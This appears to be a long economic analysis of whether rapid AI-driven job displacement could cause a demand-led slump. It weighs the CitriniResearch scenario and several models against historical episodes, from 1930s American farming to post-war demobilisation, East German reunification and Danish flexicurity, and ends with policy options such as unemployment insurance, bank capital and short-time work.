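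Finance makes the slump worse because investment funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. Some of that money comes from life insurers that the fund managers own, and so from ordinary people's retirement savings. When the loans go bad, the insurers have to raise capital or sell assets into a falling market. By June 2028 investors are also worrying about the $13 trillion mortgage market, because banks lent to people who have since lost their salaries.

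In the scenario, labour's share of GDP drops from 56 to 46 percent in four years. At the 70 and 30 percent spending rates above, a shift of that size would cut demand by 4 percent of GDP before any further rounds of spending cuts. A recession is a reasonable result if nothing replaces the lost demand. But the premise is extreme, because a similar fall in Britain's labour share during Engels' pause took decades, on Allen's disputed figures.

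It is too early for employment data to refute the scenario, because its headline unemployment rate hasn't jumped by October 2026 either.

### Is the scenario really describing a boom?

Critics replied that the scenario's own figures show output booming. Output per hour grows at rates not seen since the 1950s, and GDP grows at a mid-to-high single-digit rate before adjusting for inflation. The critics say that an economy that can make far more with less work is richer, and that the apparent catastrophe is a problem of distribution that a government could solve by taxing the winners or printing money. They add that customers save much of what companies lose in the story, such as commissions and payments for forgotten subscriptions.

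The reply is right about 2026 in the scenario but not about 2027, when real GDP is already falling. From then on, only the amount the economy could produce is booming. CitriniResearch blurs the difference between actual and potential output with the phrase "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. But everything GDP counts is also someone's income, and someone buys it, even if the buyer is a company adding to its own stocks. If that spending disappears, GDP falls.

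The critics' point about customers is stronger. In one of CitriniResearch's examples, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Workers lose $30 million, of which $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the company saves the other $15 million. If workers spend 70 percent of extra income, they cut their spending by $21 million. If owners receive the whole $30 million and spend 30 percent of it, they add back $9 million, and total spending falls by $12 million. If competition instead forces the company to pass its saving on to customers who spend 70 percent of it, and the AI suppliers' owners still spend 30 percent of their $15 million, total spending falls by only $6 million.

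In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, the economist Raghuram Rajan and Akhil Rajan also argue that the outcome depends on competition. If a few AI companies can charge high prices, they keep most of the gains while displaced office workers compete for jobs as gardeners and waiters. If many companies compete with similar models, AI is cheap, and the firms that use it can lower their prices, sell more and hire elsewhere. The Rajans think cheap AI is more likely on current trends. They also expect adoption outside a few sectors such as software to be much slower than in the scenario, partly because customers want reliable service as well as good technology.

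Losses at software companies could plausibly spread to private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds instead of banks. According to the BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), funds that lend directly to companies have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15 percent of their portfolios. Several funds often lend to the same software company. Some funds for small investors already face requests to withdraw money, and the BIS warns that losses could reach banks, partly through insurers. If the funds lost a third of their loans to these sectors, they would lose about 5 percent of their portfolios. Smaller companies would find it harder to borrow, but a crisis would require losses in many other sectors too.

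The mortgage link is weaker. CitriniResearch's typical borrower has an excellent credit record and made a 20 percent down payment. In the scenario, San Francisco house prices fall 11 percent. Someone who bought a $1 million house there with an $800,000 loan could still sell it and repay the bank. Prices would have to drop by more than a fifth before many banks lost money on recent loans, and by even more for older loans that borrowers have partly repaid. Mortgages could do damage earlier, as the scenario also describes, because families determined to keep their homes stop spending on almost everything else.

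The weakest claim is that the spiral has "no natural brake". CitriniResearch argues that cheap credit can't help because the cause is AI and not tight money. This is a good argument about jobs but a poor one about demand, because even if a government cheque never got a product manager her old job back, she would still spend it. In the scenario, the yield on ten-year US government bonds falls from 4.3 to 3.2 percent, so the government could borrow cheaply to send the cheques. The slump therefore requires very capable AI and also a political failure, which is possible but which the scenario mostly assumes.

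### How output can fall when productivity rises

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) develop the argument in a model that includes a central bank. Workers in the model spend everything they earn. Capital owners enjoy holding wealth as well as spending it, so they save more as they get richer. AI increases the share of tasks that machines can do, which raises capital's share of income.

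Because workers spend all their wages, the rest of national income has to match the only other spending in the model, which is what owners consume and firms invest. Suppose output is 100 and capital's share is 40 percent, so this other spending is 40. AI then raises capital's share to 43 percent. If the central bank leaves the interest rate (after inflation) where it was, owners and firms go on spending 40. Output has to fall until 43 percent of it equals 40, which happens at 93. In general,

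new output / old output = old capital share / new capital share

In the paper's numerical example, AI would have raised output by 10 percent at full employment, but output falls by 7 percent instead. Firms don't invest to take advantage of the new technology because they expect weak sales.

If the central bank instead adjusts interest rates to keep everyone employed, output booms, led at first by investment. Workers' consumption initially drops because their share of income shrinks before productivity has risen much, but it later exceeds its starting level. So the same technology can produce a slump or a boom, depending on monetary policy. Fornaro and Wolf say explicitly that they do not predict a slump or consider it the most likely outcome.

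Fornaro and Wolf see two difficulties for the central bank. First, when AI reduces the demand for workers, full employment requires wages to fall relative to prices. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise instead. If the central bank allows no extra inflation, the result is unemployment. Second, the interest rate needed for full employment rises during the investment boom but later drops below where it started, because workers' demand for goods is weak. If that rate drops below zero, the central bank can't cut its own rate far enough to match, and the economy is stuck with unemployment in a liquidity trap. They suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would both raise workers' incomes and lower firms' costs.

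*Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a paper by Bank of Canada economists, adds a third difficulty. In its model, AI lowers the demand for labour in the short run even when it helps workers with their tasks instead of replacing them. This causes unemployment unless the central bank supports demand, but the central bank can't lower interest rates for one sector alone. Rates low enough to get office workers re-employed might, for example, overheat construction.

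The liquidity trap seems the most convincing version of the demand argument, because it explains why cutting interest rates, the usual remedy, might fail. It was not an immediate danger in 2026. According to the BIS, investors in the middle of the year expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates, so there was room to cut them. The model's numbers also depend on a strict division between workers who own nothing and owners who don't work, whereas many Americans have both a salary and a pension fund.

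### How far would wages have to fall?

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers a much larger shock. He starts with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Machines take over the fishing, and the workers move to picking coconuts. Then machines take over that too. The workers now earn nothing, and the owners already have all the fish and coconuts they can eat, so most of the machines stand idle.

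In his numerical version, workers spend 90 percent of extra income and owners 20 percent, and everyone together also spends a fixed amount, C, that doesn't depend on income. If s is labour's share, output is

Y = C / (1 − 0.9s − 0.2(1 − s))

Output is 100 when C is 38 and the labour share is 60 percent. If AI then cuts the labour share to 5 percent and makes goods so cheap that C rises to 40, output falls to about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

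Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, partly because labour's share would have to collapse, but his own example doesn't support that reason. With C at 40, output falls below 100 once the labour share drops below about 57 percent, only three points below its starting level. His other reasons are better. People keep finding new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and foreign travel, and governments would respond before GDP had halved. This version of the model also leaves out investment. When he adds it, firms would have to invest more than half of output, up from 15 percent, to keep output at 100 after the collapse in wages. That is hard to imagine, but a fall of a few points in the labour share would require only a modest rise in investment.

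The BIS examines the same problem over decades. In a box in its June 2026 report, it simulates four futures up to 2060. In one, growth continues at 2 percent a year, and in another, AI raises it by a constant amount. In a third, AI improves itself and growth explodes. The fourth is a "demand bottleneck", in which growth speeds up and then sinks below its old trend. In this scenario, companies deciding whether to automate another task expect displaced workers to buy less and conclude that the investment won't pay.

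This is a slowdown rather than a crash. Unlike CitriniResearch's spiral, it limits itself, because automation stalls when customers run out. The model's outcome depends on how much AI profits rely on consumers, how quickly competition erodes those profits and how fast AI equipment becomes obsolete. The BIS calls these quantities uncertain and doesn't say how likely the bottleneck is.

### Would firms stop if they saw it coming?

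In the BIS's account, companies hold back because their own future sales are at risk. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms would carry on even if they could all foresee the damage.

Suppose ten identical firms sell to the same customers. A worker costs $100 and an AI system that does the same job costs $30, so replacing the worker saves $70. The worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, so their income falls by $70. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. Those sales were spread evenly over the ten firms, so the firm that replaced the worker loses only $3.50 and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

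Each further job is harder to hand over to AI. A firm acting alone keeps going until the cost of integrating AI into the next job reaches $66.50, which is the $70 saving minus its own $3.50 of lost sales. If the ten firms decided together, they would stop at $35. If s is the saving per job, ℓ the sales lost, N the number of firms and k the rate at which integration gets harder, the share of jobs that each firm automates is

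- (s − ℓ/N)/k when firms decide separately
- (s − ℓ)/k when they decide together

In the example, firms automate 1.9 times as many jobs as would be best for their combined profits. They do so even if they foresee the result, because a firm that holds back gives up its own savings and still loses sales when workers laid off by its rivals spend less. A promise to hold back together would collapse for the same reason. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would leave the decision unchanged, since neither alters what a firm gains from replacing one more worker. A tax of $31.50 on each automated job would make every firm pay for the sales that other firms lose because of its layoffs, though firms might respond by moving the work abroad.

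The logic is sound, but the result depends heavily on what owners do with the $70 saving. In the basic model they spend none of it on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the problem shrinks as owners spend more. In this example it disappears if they spend half of the saving, because that replaces the missing $35. Assuming that owners spend little may be reasonable for a single industry, but not for a whole economy, where their money also pays for other goods and for investment. The two economists describe their simplifications as conservative and think the real problem is probably worse. That seems doubtful, because the model has no investment or central bank.

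The model also doesn't contain a slump in the usual sense. Firms earn less and displaced workers are poorer, but output never drops, because each firm produces the same amount before and after automating and prices fall until customers buy all of it. The paper is therefore better evidence that firms may automate too much than that the economy would shrink.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also seem to contradict the Rajans on competition, but they are mostly discussing different markets. The Rajans want competition among the companies that sell AI, which they expect to spread the gains. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that more competition among the companies that buy AI makes the layoff trap worse, because each firm bears a smaller part of the damage. A world with cheap AI and thousands of competing firms using it could have both low prices and too many layoffs.

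An unusual sign of the layoff trap would be profits falling while firms cut staff and costs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that AI has not yet displaced enough workers for this to show.

### Did better farming cause the Great Depression?

The closest claimed precedent is American agriculture in the 1920s and 1930s. "Mobility Constraints, Productivity Trends, and Extended Crises" (Delli Gatti, Gallegati, Greenwald, Russo and Stiglitz, 2012) argues that farm productivity grew faster than demand for food, so prices and farm incomes fell. In this account, many farmers should have moved to the cities but couldn't afford to, because falling incomes had destroyed their savings and the value of their land. They stayed in farming and bought fewer manufactured goods, so factories laid people off, and the unemployed factory workers bought less food.

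A simple calculation shows why producing more food could hurt farmers. Suppose a 1 percent fall in the price of food makes people buy half a percent more. If farms produce 10 percent more and nobody leaves farming, the price has to fall by about 17 percent to sell it all, and farmers' total revenue drops by 9 percent.

But city families who pay less for food can spend the difference on something else. As with AI, demand falls only if the losers cut their spending by more than the winners raise theirs. Farmers in 1930 plausibly did cut theirs by more, because many had large debts fixed in dollars and owed the bank the same amount even if their income halved.

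More than a fifth of American workers were in farming in 1930, so their troubles were bound to affect the wider economy. But the theory doesn't fit the timing well. Farm output per worker rose much faster after 1940 than in the 1920s, and the mass departure from farming after 1945 brought no depression. Stiglitz can answer that people were able to move by then because wartime spending had paid for factory jobs and training. On that account, the lack of other work mattered more than the rise in farm productivity.

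Another difficulty is that the farm losses were small compared with the fall in national product. On Department of Agriculture figures, farmers' net income fell by roughly $4 billion between 1929 and 1932, while national product fell by $45 billion. The Depression itself also caused much of the $4 billion loss by lowering the price of nearly everything.

The monetary explanation fits more of the evidence. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz showed that the money supply fell by about a third between 1929 and 1933, as banks failed and the Federal Reserve did too little to stop the decline. Falling prices made debts harder to repay, and surviving banks lent less. Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs found in 1985 that countries that left the gold standard sooner, and so could expand their money supply, also recovered sooner. The explanation based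 on trapped farmers can't easily account for that pattern.

The recovery still gives the farm theory some support. US industrial production rose by 57 percent between March and July 1933, just after the United States had begun to let the dollar fall against gold. In "Recovery from the Great Depression" (2019), Joshua Hausman, Paul Rhode and Johannes Wieland found that the cheaper dollar raised crop prices, and that car sales then grew fastest where farmers gained most. Moving income to indebted farmers who were eager to spend it did raise demand. But farming had not become less productive in those four months, and the surplus farmers had not moved to the cities. Falling farm incomes probably deepened the Depression, but a change in monetary policy reversed part of the damage while the supposed cause remained.

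## How much did preparation and institutions change past outcomes?

England had a legal system of poor relief more than 150 years before the spinning jenny. After the disastrous harvests of 1596 and 1597, Parliament in 1601 required every parish to tax its residents and support its own poor. This Old Poor Law later supported many people who lost their work to machines, though nobody had designed it for that purpose. In *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, Vickers and Ziebarth (2019) call this a "passive" response, one that follows from rules already in force, as opposed to an "active" response, which a government makes because of the shock itself. They cite research by Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun, who found that poor relief reduced food riots through most of the 18th century.

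### Poor relief, factory laws and schools

Some parishes topped up low wages. If a family needed 12 shillings a week and the father earned 9, the parish paid 3. If his employer then cut the wage to 7, the parish paid 5, so the family's income stayed the same and the employer in effect kept 2 shillings of the relief. A Royal Commission made this argument against the system in 1834. Parliament agreed and tried to stop relief for people living at home, so that the poor would have to enter workhouses harsh enough to deter most of them. The economic historian Mark Blaug argued in the 1960s that the commissioners had reversed cause and effect, and that parishes topped up wages because work was already scarce.

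The new law came just as the number of handloom weavers began to fall quickly. It probably made less difference than might be expected from the timing, because many districts in the industrial north kept paying relief to people living at home. The old law had also discouraged people from looking for work elsewhere, because they generally had a right to relief only in their home parish. British poor relief therefore helped prevent hunger and unrest, but did very little to move people into new jobs.

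The Factory Acts did even less for displaced workers, since they protected people who had factory jobs. The act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week. The act of 1847 limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day. The benefit to children is hard to measure. Another economic historian, Clark Nardinelli, argued in 1980 that the mills already needed fewer children and that the 1833 act only sped up the decline in child employment.

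England began to provide elementary schools everywhere only after 1870, a century after the spinning jenny, and its state secondary schools charged fees until the 1940s. The United States moved much faster. Between 1910 and 1940, the share of American teenagers enrolled in secondary school rose from 18 to 71 percent, and the share who graduated rose from 9 to 51 percent, according to *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State* (Goldin and Katz, 2011). *Why the United States Led in Education* reports that by the mid-1950s the United States was 35 years ahead of the United Kingdom in schooling 14- to 17-year-olds.

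Goldin and Katz (2003) attributed at most 5 percent of the rise in enrolment to school-attendance and child-labour laws. Families already had a strong reason to use the schools. *Human Capital and Social Capital* (Goldin and Katz, 1998) estimates that a high-school education brought a return of about 12 percent a year in 1914.

High schools probably helped young women become typists and secretaries in the towns that automated their telephone exchanges, but they did nothing for operators who had left school years before. Better schools probably would not have helped the weavers either, because Lancashire in 1820 had few office jobs for educated people.

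### Thirteen million Americans leave the armed forces

In August 1945 the US government predicted that up to 8 million people, more than 13 percent of the civilian labour force, could be unemployed by the following spring. Government purchases had been almost half of GDP at the height of the war, and they fell by 70 percent within a year. The armed forces released 13 million people, about 6 million of them by January 1946. Yet unemployment rose only from 1 percent in early 1945 to a peak of 4.2 percent in spring 1946. *Why Didn't the U.S. Unemployment Rate Rise at the End of WWII?* (Fujita, Ramey and Roded, 2024) investigates why the increase was so small.

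One reason is that the labour force shrank by 10 percent in a year. Of every 100 people, 10 left, and about 4 of the remaining 90 were unemployed. If all 10 had looked for work and found none, unemployment would have been about 14 percent, close to what the government had feared. Many of them would have found jobs, so 14 percent is an upper limit.

In January 1946, almost 20 percent of veterans said they were taking a holiday before starting work. About 20 million women had worked at some point during the war, and 4.2 million of them did not work afterwards. In a 1951 survey, half of these 4.2 million gave family responsibilities as the reason, and only 4 percent said they had lost a job or found nothing suitable.

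Fujita and colleagues take these answers as a sign that most of the women left for family reasons. But other evidence points to layoffs. Of the women who worked in aircraft, weapons and shipbuilding plants in spring 1945, only 34 percent still had a job the next winter, compared with 74 percent of the men. People explaining a decision five years later may also make it sound more voluntary than it was.

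The best-known preparation was the GI Bill, which Congress passed in June 1944, more than a year before the war ended. It paid for veterans' education, guaranteed home loans and gave unemployed veterans $20 a week for up to a year. The share of men aged 20 to 24 in school rose from 8 percent in 1940 to 22 percent in autumn 1946. That autumn, almost 9 percent of all veterans, roughly a million people, were studying. If all of them had been unemployed instead, the national unemployment rate would have been a little under 2 percentage points higher.

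But GI Bill enrolment surged only in the autumn, after unemployment had peaked in the spring. The bill's unemployment benefit can't explain the low peak either, since veterans used less than 20 percent of the money set aside for it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Unemployment was also low in 1919, before a severe recession began in 1920, although soldiers left the US Army after the First World War with just $60 and a ticket home. The GI Bill greatly helped veterans' education, but it deserves only a small part of the credit for the smooth transition.

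Most people found work because employers were hiring. In a sample of 290 workers who lost civilian jobs around the end of the war, 86 percent had a job a year later, about four fifths of them in a different industry. These workers tended to move into lower-paying occupations, whereas veterans surpassed their pre-war position within eight months. The sample covers only people who worked in 1950, so it leaves out those who never returned to work and makes the transition look easier than it was.

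The usual explanation for all this hiring is pent-up demand. Families saved during the war because there was little to buy, then spent those savings afterwards. Coolidge Review's *The Mystery of the Missing Depression* disputes this because consumer spending rose by only about $14 billion between 1945 and 1946, which made up for at most 20 percent of the fall in government spending. Fujita and colleagues add that households as a whole did not run down their savings. They think the war had kept people and firms from replacing cars, houses and machines, so investment surged as soon as these could be produced again. This is still a kind of pent-up demand, but it doesn't depend on households spending their wartime savings.

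The size of the shock is also uncertain. Official figures show real GDP falling by 24 percent, but an essay from the Independent Institute treats this depression as a statistical illusion. Wartime GDP counted tanks and bombers at prices the government had set, so it is a poor measure of living standards.

The government had planned how fast to release the soldiers, but the boom that employed them was unplanned. Pruitt quotes a mid-1945 Senate report warning that the country was "largely unprepared to overcome unemployment on a large scale".

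### East Germany after 1990

East Germany got better institutions than any other former communist country, but it lost more jobs. The table compares it with its neighbours between 1989 and 1992. The East German figures come from *From Reunification to Economic Integration* (Burda and Hunt, 2001), and those for the other countries are sums of the yearly growth rates in the same paper.

| | Change in GDP | Change in employment |
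|---|---|---|
| East Germany | −30% | −35% |
| Hungary | −18% | −21% |
| Slovakia | −22% | −13% |
| Poland | −16% | −11% |
| Czech Republic | −15% | −9% |

On 1 July 1990 East German wages were converted into West German marks at one to one. IWH's *The Nasty Gap* likens this to a fourfold rise in the value of the currency. Western trade unions then negotiated large pay rises in the east. By 1991 eastern wages were half the western level, but manufacturing workers in the east produced 18 percent as much as those in the west. Labour per mark of output therefore cost well over twice as much in the east. Within five years, 70 percent of industrial jobs in the east had disappeared, according to Economics Observatory's *Germany's reunification*.

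Transfers from western Germany to the east exceeded 1.5 trillion marks between 1990 and 2000 and ran at about 5 percent of German GDP a year. Between 40 and 45 percent of this was social benefits, which started automatically because the east had adopted western law. Sinn (2002), in *Germany's Economic Unification*, calculated that every third mark spent in the east came from the west.

The transfers protected living standards. Consumption per person rose from 43 percent of the western level in 1991 to 73 percent in 1995, and 81 percent of easterners saw their incomes rise during the transition. The transfers also paid for roads, telephones and new equipment.

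They did not bring the jobs back. The share of working-age eastern Germans with a job fell from 83 percent in 1990 to 65 percent in 1999. Unemployment in 1992 was 33 percent, counting people in early retirement, training schemes and make-work jobs. A net 1.9 million people left between 1989 and 2013, which kept unemployment from rising higher. The Economics Observatory reports that, decades later, people who went through the mass layoffs trusted politics less and had stronger preferences for radical parties.

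The comparison with the neighbours isn't entirely fair, because East Germans could immediately buy western goods and move west, which made their shock larger. The cheap Czech currency protected jobs for some years, but it also let firms postpone reform and contributed to a banking crisis in 1996–97. Still, Sinn thinks eastern wages were too high, as do Burda and Hunt. If they are right, German institutions protected incomes but also caused some of the job losses.

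### Four American crises

When share prices crashed in 1929, the United States had neither national deposit insurance nor unemployment insurance. About 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Depositors had good reason to run, because those who arrived last could lose their savings. Federal deposit insurance began in January 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year. Insurance explains only part of the drop in failures, because the weakest banks had already closed and the government had put new capital into many others.

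| Crisis | Peak unemployment | Time above 6 percent | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–33 | about 25% | about 11 years | No national insurance for deposits or wages |
| 2001 | 6.3% | 5 months | Both kinds of insurance, interest-rate cuts, tax rebates |
| 2008 | 10.0% | 6 years | The same insurance, bank rescues, a $787 billion stimulus |
| 2020 | 14.8% | 1 year | The same insurance, cheques to households, $600 a week in extra benefits |

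The 2008 crisis is a better test of protections than the 2001 crisis, which never seriously threatened the banks. In 2008, ordinary depositors mostly stayed calm, and the worst runs hit parts of finance that deposit insurance didn't cover, such as money-market funds. The Treasury had to guarantee those funds in the middle of the panic.

The economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi estimated in 2010 that without the government's response to the financial crisis, US output that year would have been 11.5 percent lower and 8.5 million more jobs would have been lost. They used a model in which government spending raises output, so their result partly follows from that assumption. Another reason for caution is that in January 2009 Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein expected unemployment to peak at about 8 percent with a stimulus and 9 percent without one. The stimulus passed, and unemployment reached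 10 percent.

In 2020 unemployment rose higher than after 2008 but fell much faster, mainly because most of the closed businesses reopened. The effect of government aid is easier to see in incomes. The US poverty rate, counting government benefits as income, fell from about 12 to 9 percent in 2020, even though millions of people were out of work.

### Easy dismissal and generous benefits in Denmark

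Danish firms can dismiss workers almost as easily as American firms can, but dismissed workers get far more help in Denmark. *Danish Flexicurity* (Kreiner and Svarer, 2022) compares the help the two countries offer.

| | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of unemployment insurance | 24 months | 6 months |
| Share of former net income after 3 months, low-paid single person | 83% | 57% |
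| Same person in the third year | 67% | 8% |
| Public spending on job-search help and training | 2.0% of GDP | 0.1% of GDP |
| Employment rate | 75% | 71% |

Generous unemployment benefits and easy dismissal of workers did not keep unemployment low on their own. Denmark had both in the 1980s, when people could draw benefits almost indefinitely and training was voluntary, yet unemployment averaged more than 10 percent between 1980 and 1994. In the early 1990s, 40 percent of those on unemployment insurance were either not looking for work or not ready to take it.

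In 1994, just after unemployment had peaked at 14 percent, Denmark made job search and training compulsory for unemployed people. Later changes reduced how long they could claim benefits. Unemployment averaged 4.4 percent over the 15 years to 2020. Kreiner and Svarer, who have both advised the Danish government, attribute most of the fall to the compulsory programmes. Randomised trials support part of that claim, though the results were weaker for people who were ill or had been out of work for a long time. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because unemployment had already peaked before the reform and Danish firms gained more control over wages in the 1990s.

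Danish employment fell sharply in the deep recession after 2008 and stayed low for a long time, but most people who became unemployed were out of work only briefly, according to IZA World of Labor's *The Danish labor market, 2000–2016*.

Some Danish workers still lose from new technology. One study that Kreiner and Svarer cite found that industrial robots raised average real wages but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing. The Danish system seems good at getting people back to work but much less able to restore the value of skills that employers no longer need.

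### Are good institutions just a sign of a rich country?

Rich, well-governed countries can build better institutions and may also suffer milder shocks. If so, comparisons between countries overstate how much the institutions helped. The same problem affects comparisons between American states. *America's Graduation from High School* found that the states that expanded high schools early were richer, had more equally distributed wealth and had less manufacturing than the others. Those states might have coped better with new factory machines even without the schools.

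Wealth alone can't explain the difference between Denmark and the United States, because income per person is similar. But 63 percent of Danes have confidence in their government, compared with 31 percent of Americans. That trust may make people more willing to pay for the system and less likely to abuse it. Denmark's history is more informative than this comparison, because the country was already a rich democracy when its older system failed.

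The best evidence comes from places that differed in little except policy. Gary Richardson and William Troost studied one such case, Mississippi, in a 2009 paper. The border between two Federal Reserve districts split the state into halves with the same state government and similar local economies. When a banking panic began in late 1930, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta lent freely to troubled banks in the southern half, but the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis did not do the same in the northern half. In the year to July 1931, the number of open banks fell 10 percent in the south, from 135 to 121, and 20 percent in the north, from 165 to 132.

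In a 2016 paper, Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani compared parts of the United States with more and less generous unemployment insurance. They found that where benefits were one standard deviation more generous, a bad shock reduced employment growth by about 7 percent less, a modest effect. Together, the two studies suggest that institutions soften shocks, and that emergency lending to banks can help much more than somewhat higher benefits.

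### What preparation consisted of

Money helped most when it came from outside the damaged area. Under the Old Poor Law, a village that had lost its spinning work had to pay for relief out of its own shrinking income, while East Germany could draw on West Germany's much larger and richer economy. The ability to borrow also mattered. The United States funded the GI Bill while its federal debt was larger than its yearly GDP. Matching Denmark's spending on job-search help and training would cost the United States about $440 billion a year.

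Governments also needed people and systems to carry out their plans. Britain passed factory laws in 1802 and 1819, but mill owners largely ignored them until the 1833 act created paid inspectors, and even then there were only four for the whole country. In Denmark, an unemployed person meets a caseworker within the first month. In 2020, many American states had computer systems too old to pay each worker a set percentage of lost wages, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits. As a result, more than two thirds of eligible workers could get more in benefits than they had earned at work.

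Rules already in force saved time, but only if they covered the people who needed help. Vickers and Ziebarth note that disability insurance became one of the most important American responses to the loss of factory jobs, although Congress had created it for another purpose. To qualify, people had to show that they could not work, which gave them a reason not to look for a job. The United States also had a programme for workers who had lost their jobs to imports, but applicants had to show that trade was the cause. *The China Syndrome* reports that disability payments rose more than thirty times as much as payments from that programme in the places that competed with Chinese goods. Unemployment insurance pays a laid-off bookkeeper whether he lost the job to software, imports or a recession, but in most American states it runs out after six months.

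## What could governments do before and during a rapid correction?

A central bank can cut interest rates in a day, but building up banks' capital or replacing the computer systems used to pay unemployment benefits takes years. A government that waits until a correction has started therefore has fewer measures to choose from, and some of those suit only one kind of correction.

### What has to exist beforehand

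Bank capital matters mainly in an investment bust. It is the shareholders' own money in a bank, and it absorbs losses first. Suppose regulators require $8 of capital for every $100 of loans, and a bank with $100 of loans loses $4 on data-centre companies. If it started with $12 of capital, it still meets the rule and can keep lending. If it started with $8, it has $4 left, which supports only $50 of loans. It then has to find new shareholders during a panic or cut its lending by almost half. Regulators can make banks build up extra capital in good years and let them use it in bad ones. Britain does this, but the United States had never used its version by 2025. Raising the requirement after losses have begun would only make banks lend less.

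Requiring funds and insurers to report whom they lend to is cheaper. If three private funds each lend $1 billion to the same data-centre company, and all three have borrowed from the same bank, neither the funds nor the bank can see the whole risk. A regulator can add it up only if it has those reports. Reporting doesn't prevent losses, but it helps lenders tell which borrowers are in trouble, so they are less likely to cut off healthy ones.

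Unemployment insurance helps in both kinds of correction, but the American system is in poor shape. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unemployment Insurance Holding the Line* reports that benefits average less than 40 percent of wages and that most states fail the federal standard for reserves. Many also have old software and too few staff. California's fund owed the federal government nearly $21 billion in November 2025, according to Melhorn, who writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Fortune (2026) notes that the federal taxes that fund the system haven't changed since the 1980s, though the system supported one in six American adults during the pandemic. NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), a brief from a workers' advocacy group, argues for repairing the system now, because politicians have so far tried to do so only during crises.

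An automatic trigger would at least remove the wait for Congress. On 23 October 2026, four Democratic senators introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (US Senate, 2026), which would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. People could draw benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The bill lapses if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January. Even if it passes, the 26-week rule might not apply until 2028.

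A threshold of 8.5 percent suits a sharp recession better than a long displacement. In the earlier model, where displaced workers queue for other work, the fast transition pushes total unemployment to about 9 percent, so the longer benefits would start only near the peak. In the slow transition, unemployment peaks at about 5.5 percent and never reaches the threshold, although displaced workers search for just as long. If the search takes two years on average, 78 percent of them would still be looking after 26 weeks and 61 percent after 52. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues more generally that unemployment insurance exists to cover temporary losses of income, and that a structural change lasts longer. A trigger based on how many people have been out of work for more than six months would probably fit displacement better.

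### Half pay for an extra 5 percent of workers

All of this needs room in the public budget, and a rough calculation shows how much. The median full-time American worker earns about $1,250 a week, or $65,000 a year, and the labour force is about 170 million people. Suppose an extra 5 percent of them, 8.5 million people, lose their jobs and each receives half the median wage:

8.5 million × $32,500 = about $276 billion a year

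That is 0.9 percent of a GDP of $32 trillion, or about a quarter of what Van Nieuwerburgh expects the country to spend on data centres. The United States has financed a larger expense before, when it paid more than $500 billion in unemployment benefits in 2020.

The true cost would be higher. If each worker also stopped paying $15,000 a year in taxes, the government would lose another $128 billion, bringing the total to about 1.3 percent of GDP. Displaced office workers might have earned more than the median. Paying 8.5 million people half of a $100,000 salary would cost $425 billion before lost taxes.

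How long support lasts matters as much as its level. In the queue model, total unemployment averages 0.4 years per worker in the economy, so paying everyone who is unemployed half their wages until they find work would cost about $2.2 trillion over the whole transition at either speed.

### The first weeks and months

Interest-rate cuts are the quickest response and suit an investment bust, because they lower borrowers' interest costs and support house and share prices. In a slump caused by workers losing their jobs to machines, rate cuts still support spending, but they also make it cheaper for firms to finance those machines.

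Direct payments support spending in either case. Sending $1,000 to each of about 270 million adults would cost $270 billion, almost as much as paying 8.5 million people half their wages for a year. A displaced worker would get less than two weeks' worth of that half pay. The main advantage of direct payments is that nobody has to apply or explain how they lost a job. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that payments start automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. A slow displacement might never trigger these payments either.

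Under short-time work, a firm cuts its employees' hours instead of dismissing some of them, and the state pays part of the lost wages. *Should We Insure Workers or Jobs During Recessions?* (Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre, 2021) reports that more than 16 percent of working-age people in Germany, France, Italy and Britain were on such schemes in April 2020. Short-time work has a better record of handling a sudden surge in claims than any other labour measure. The share of working-age Americans on unemployment insurance also rose from about 2 to 12 percent that month, but many states paid late.

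Short-time work also seems cheap. A study of Italy in the recession after 2008, using differences in the rules on which firms could join, estimated that each euro paid to a worker cost the government €1.07 after counting changes in behaviour. The usual estimates for unemployment insurance are $1.50 to $2.50 per dollar, because people stay out of work longer when benefits are more generous.

The scheme works well only if the old job comes back. German workers who went on short-time work in that recession had regained their earnings after three years. In Italy, where the slump lasted longer, workers still earned 30 percent less. *Subsidizing labour hoarding in recessions* (Landais and Giupponi, 2022) also finds that unproductive firms are especially likely to join, which keeps workers from moving to better ones when the shock persists. Short-time work therefore suits a restaurant that loses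 customers after a crash in AI shares, but not an office whose software now does the bookkeeping.

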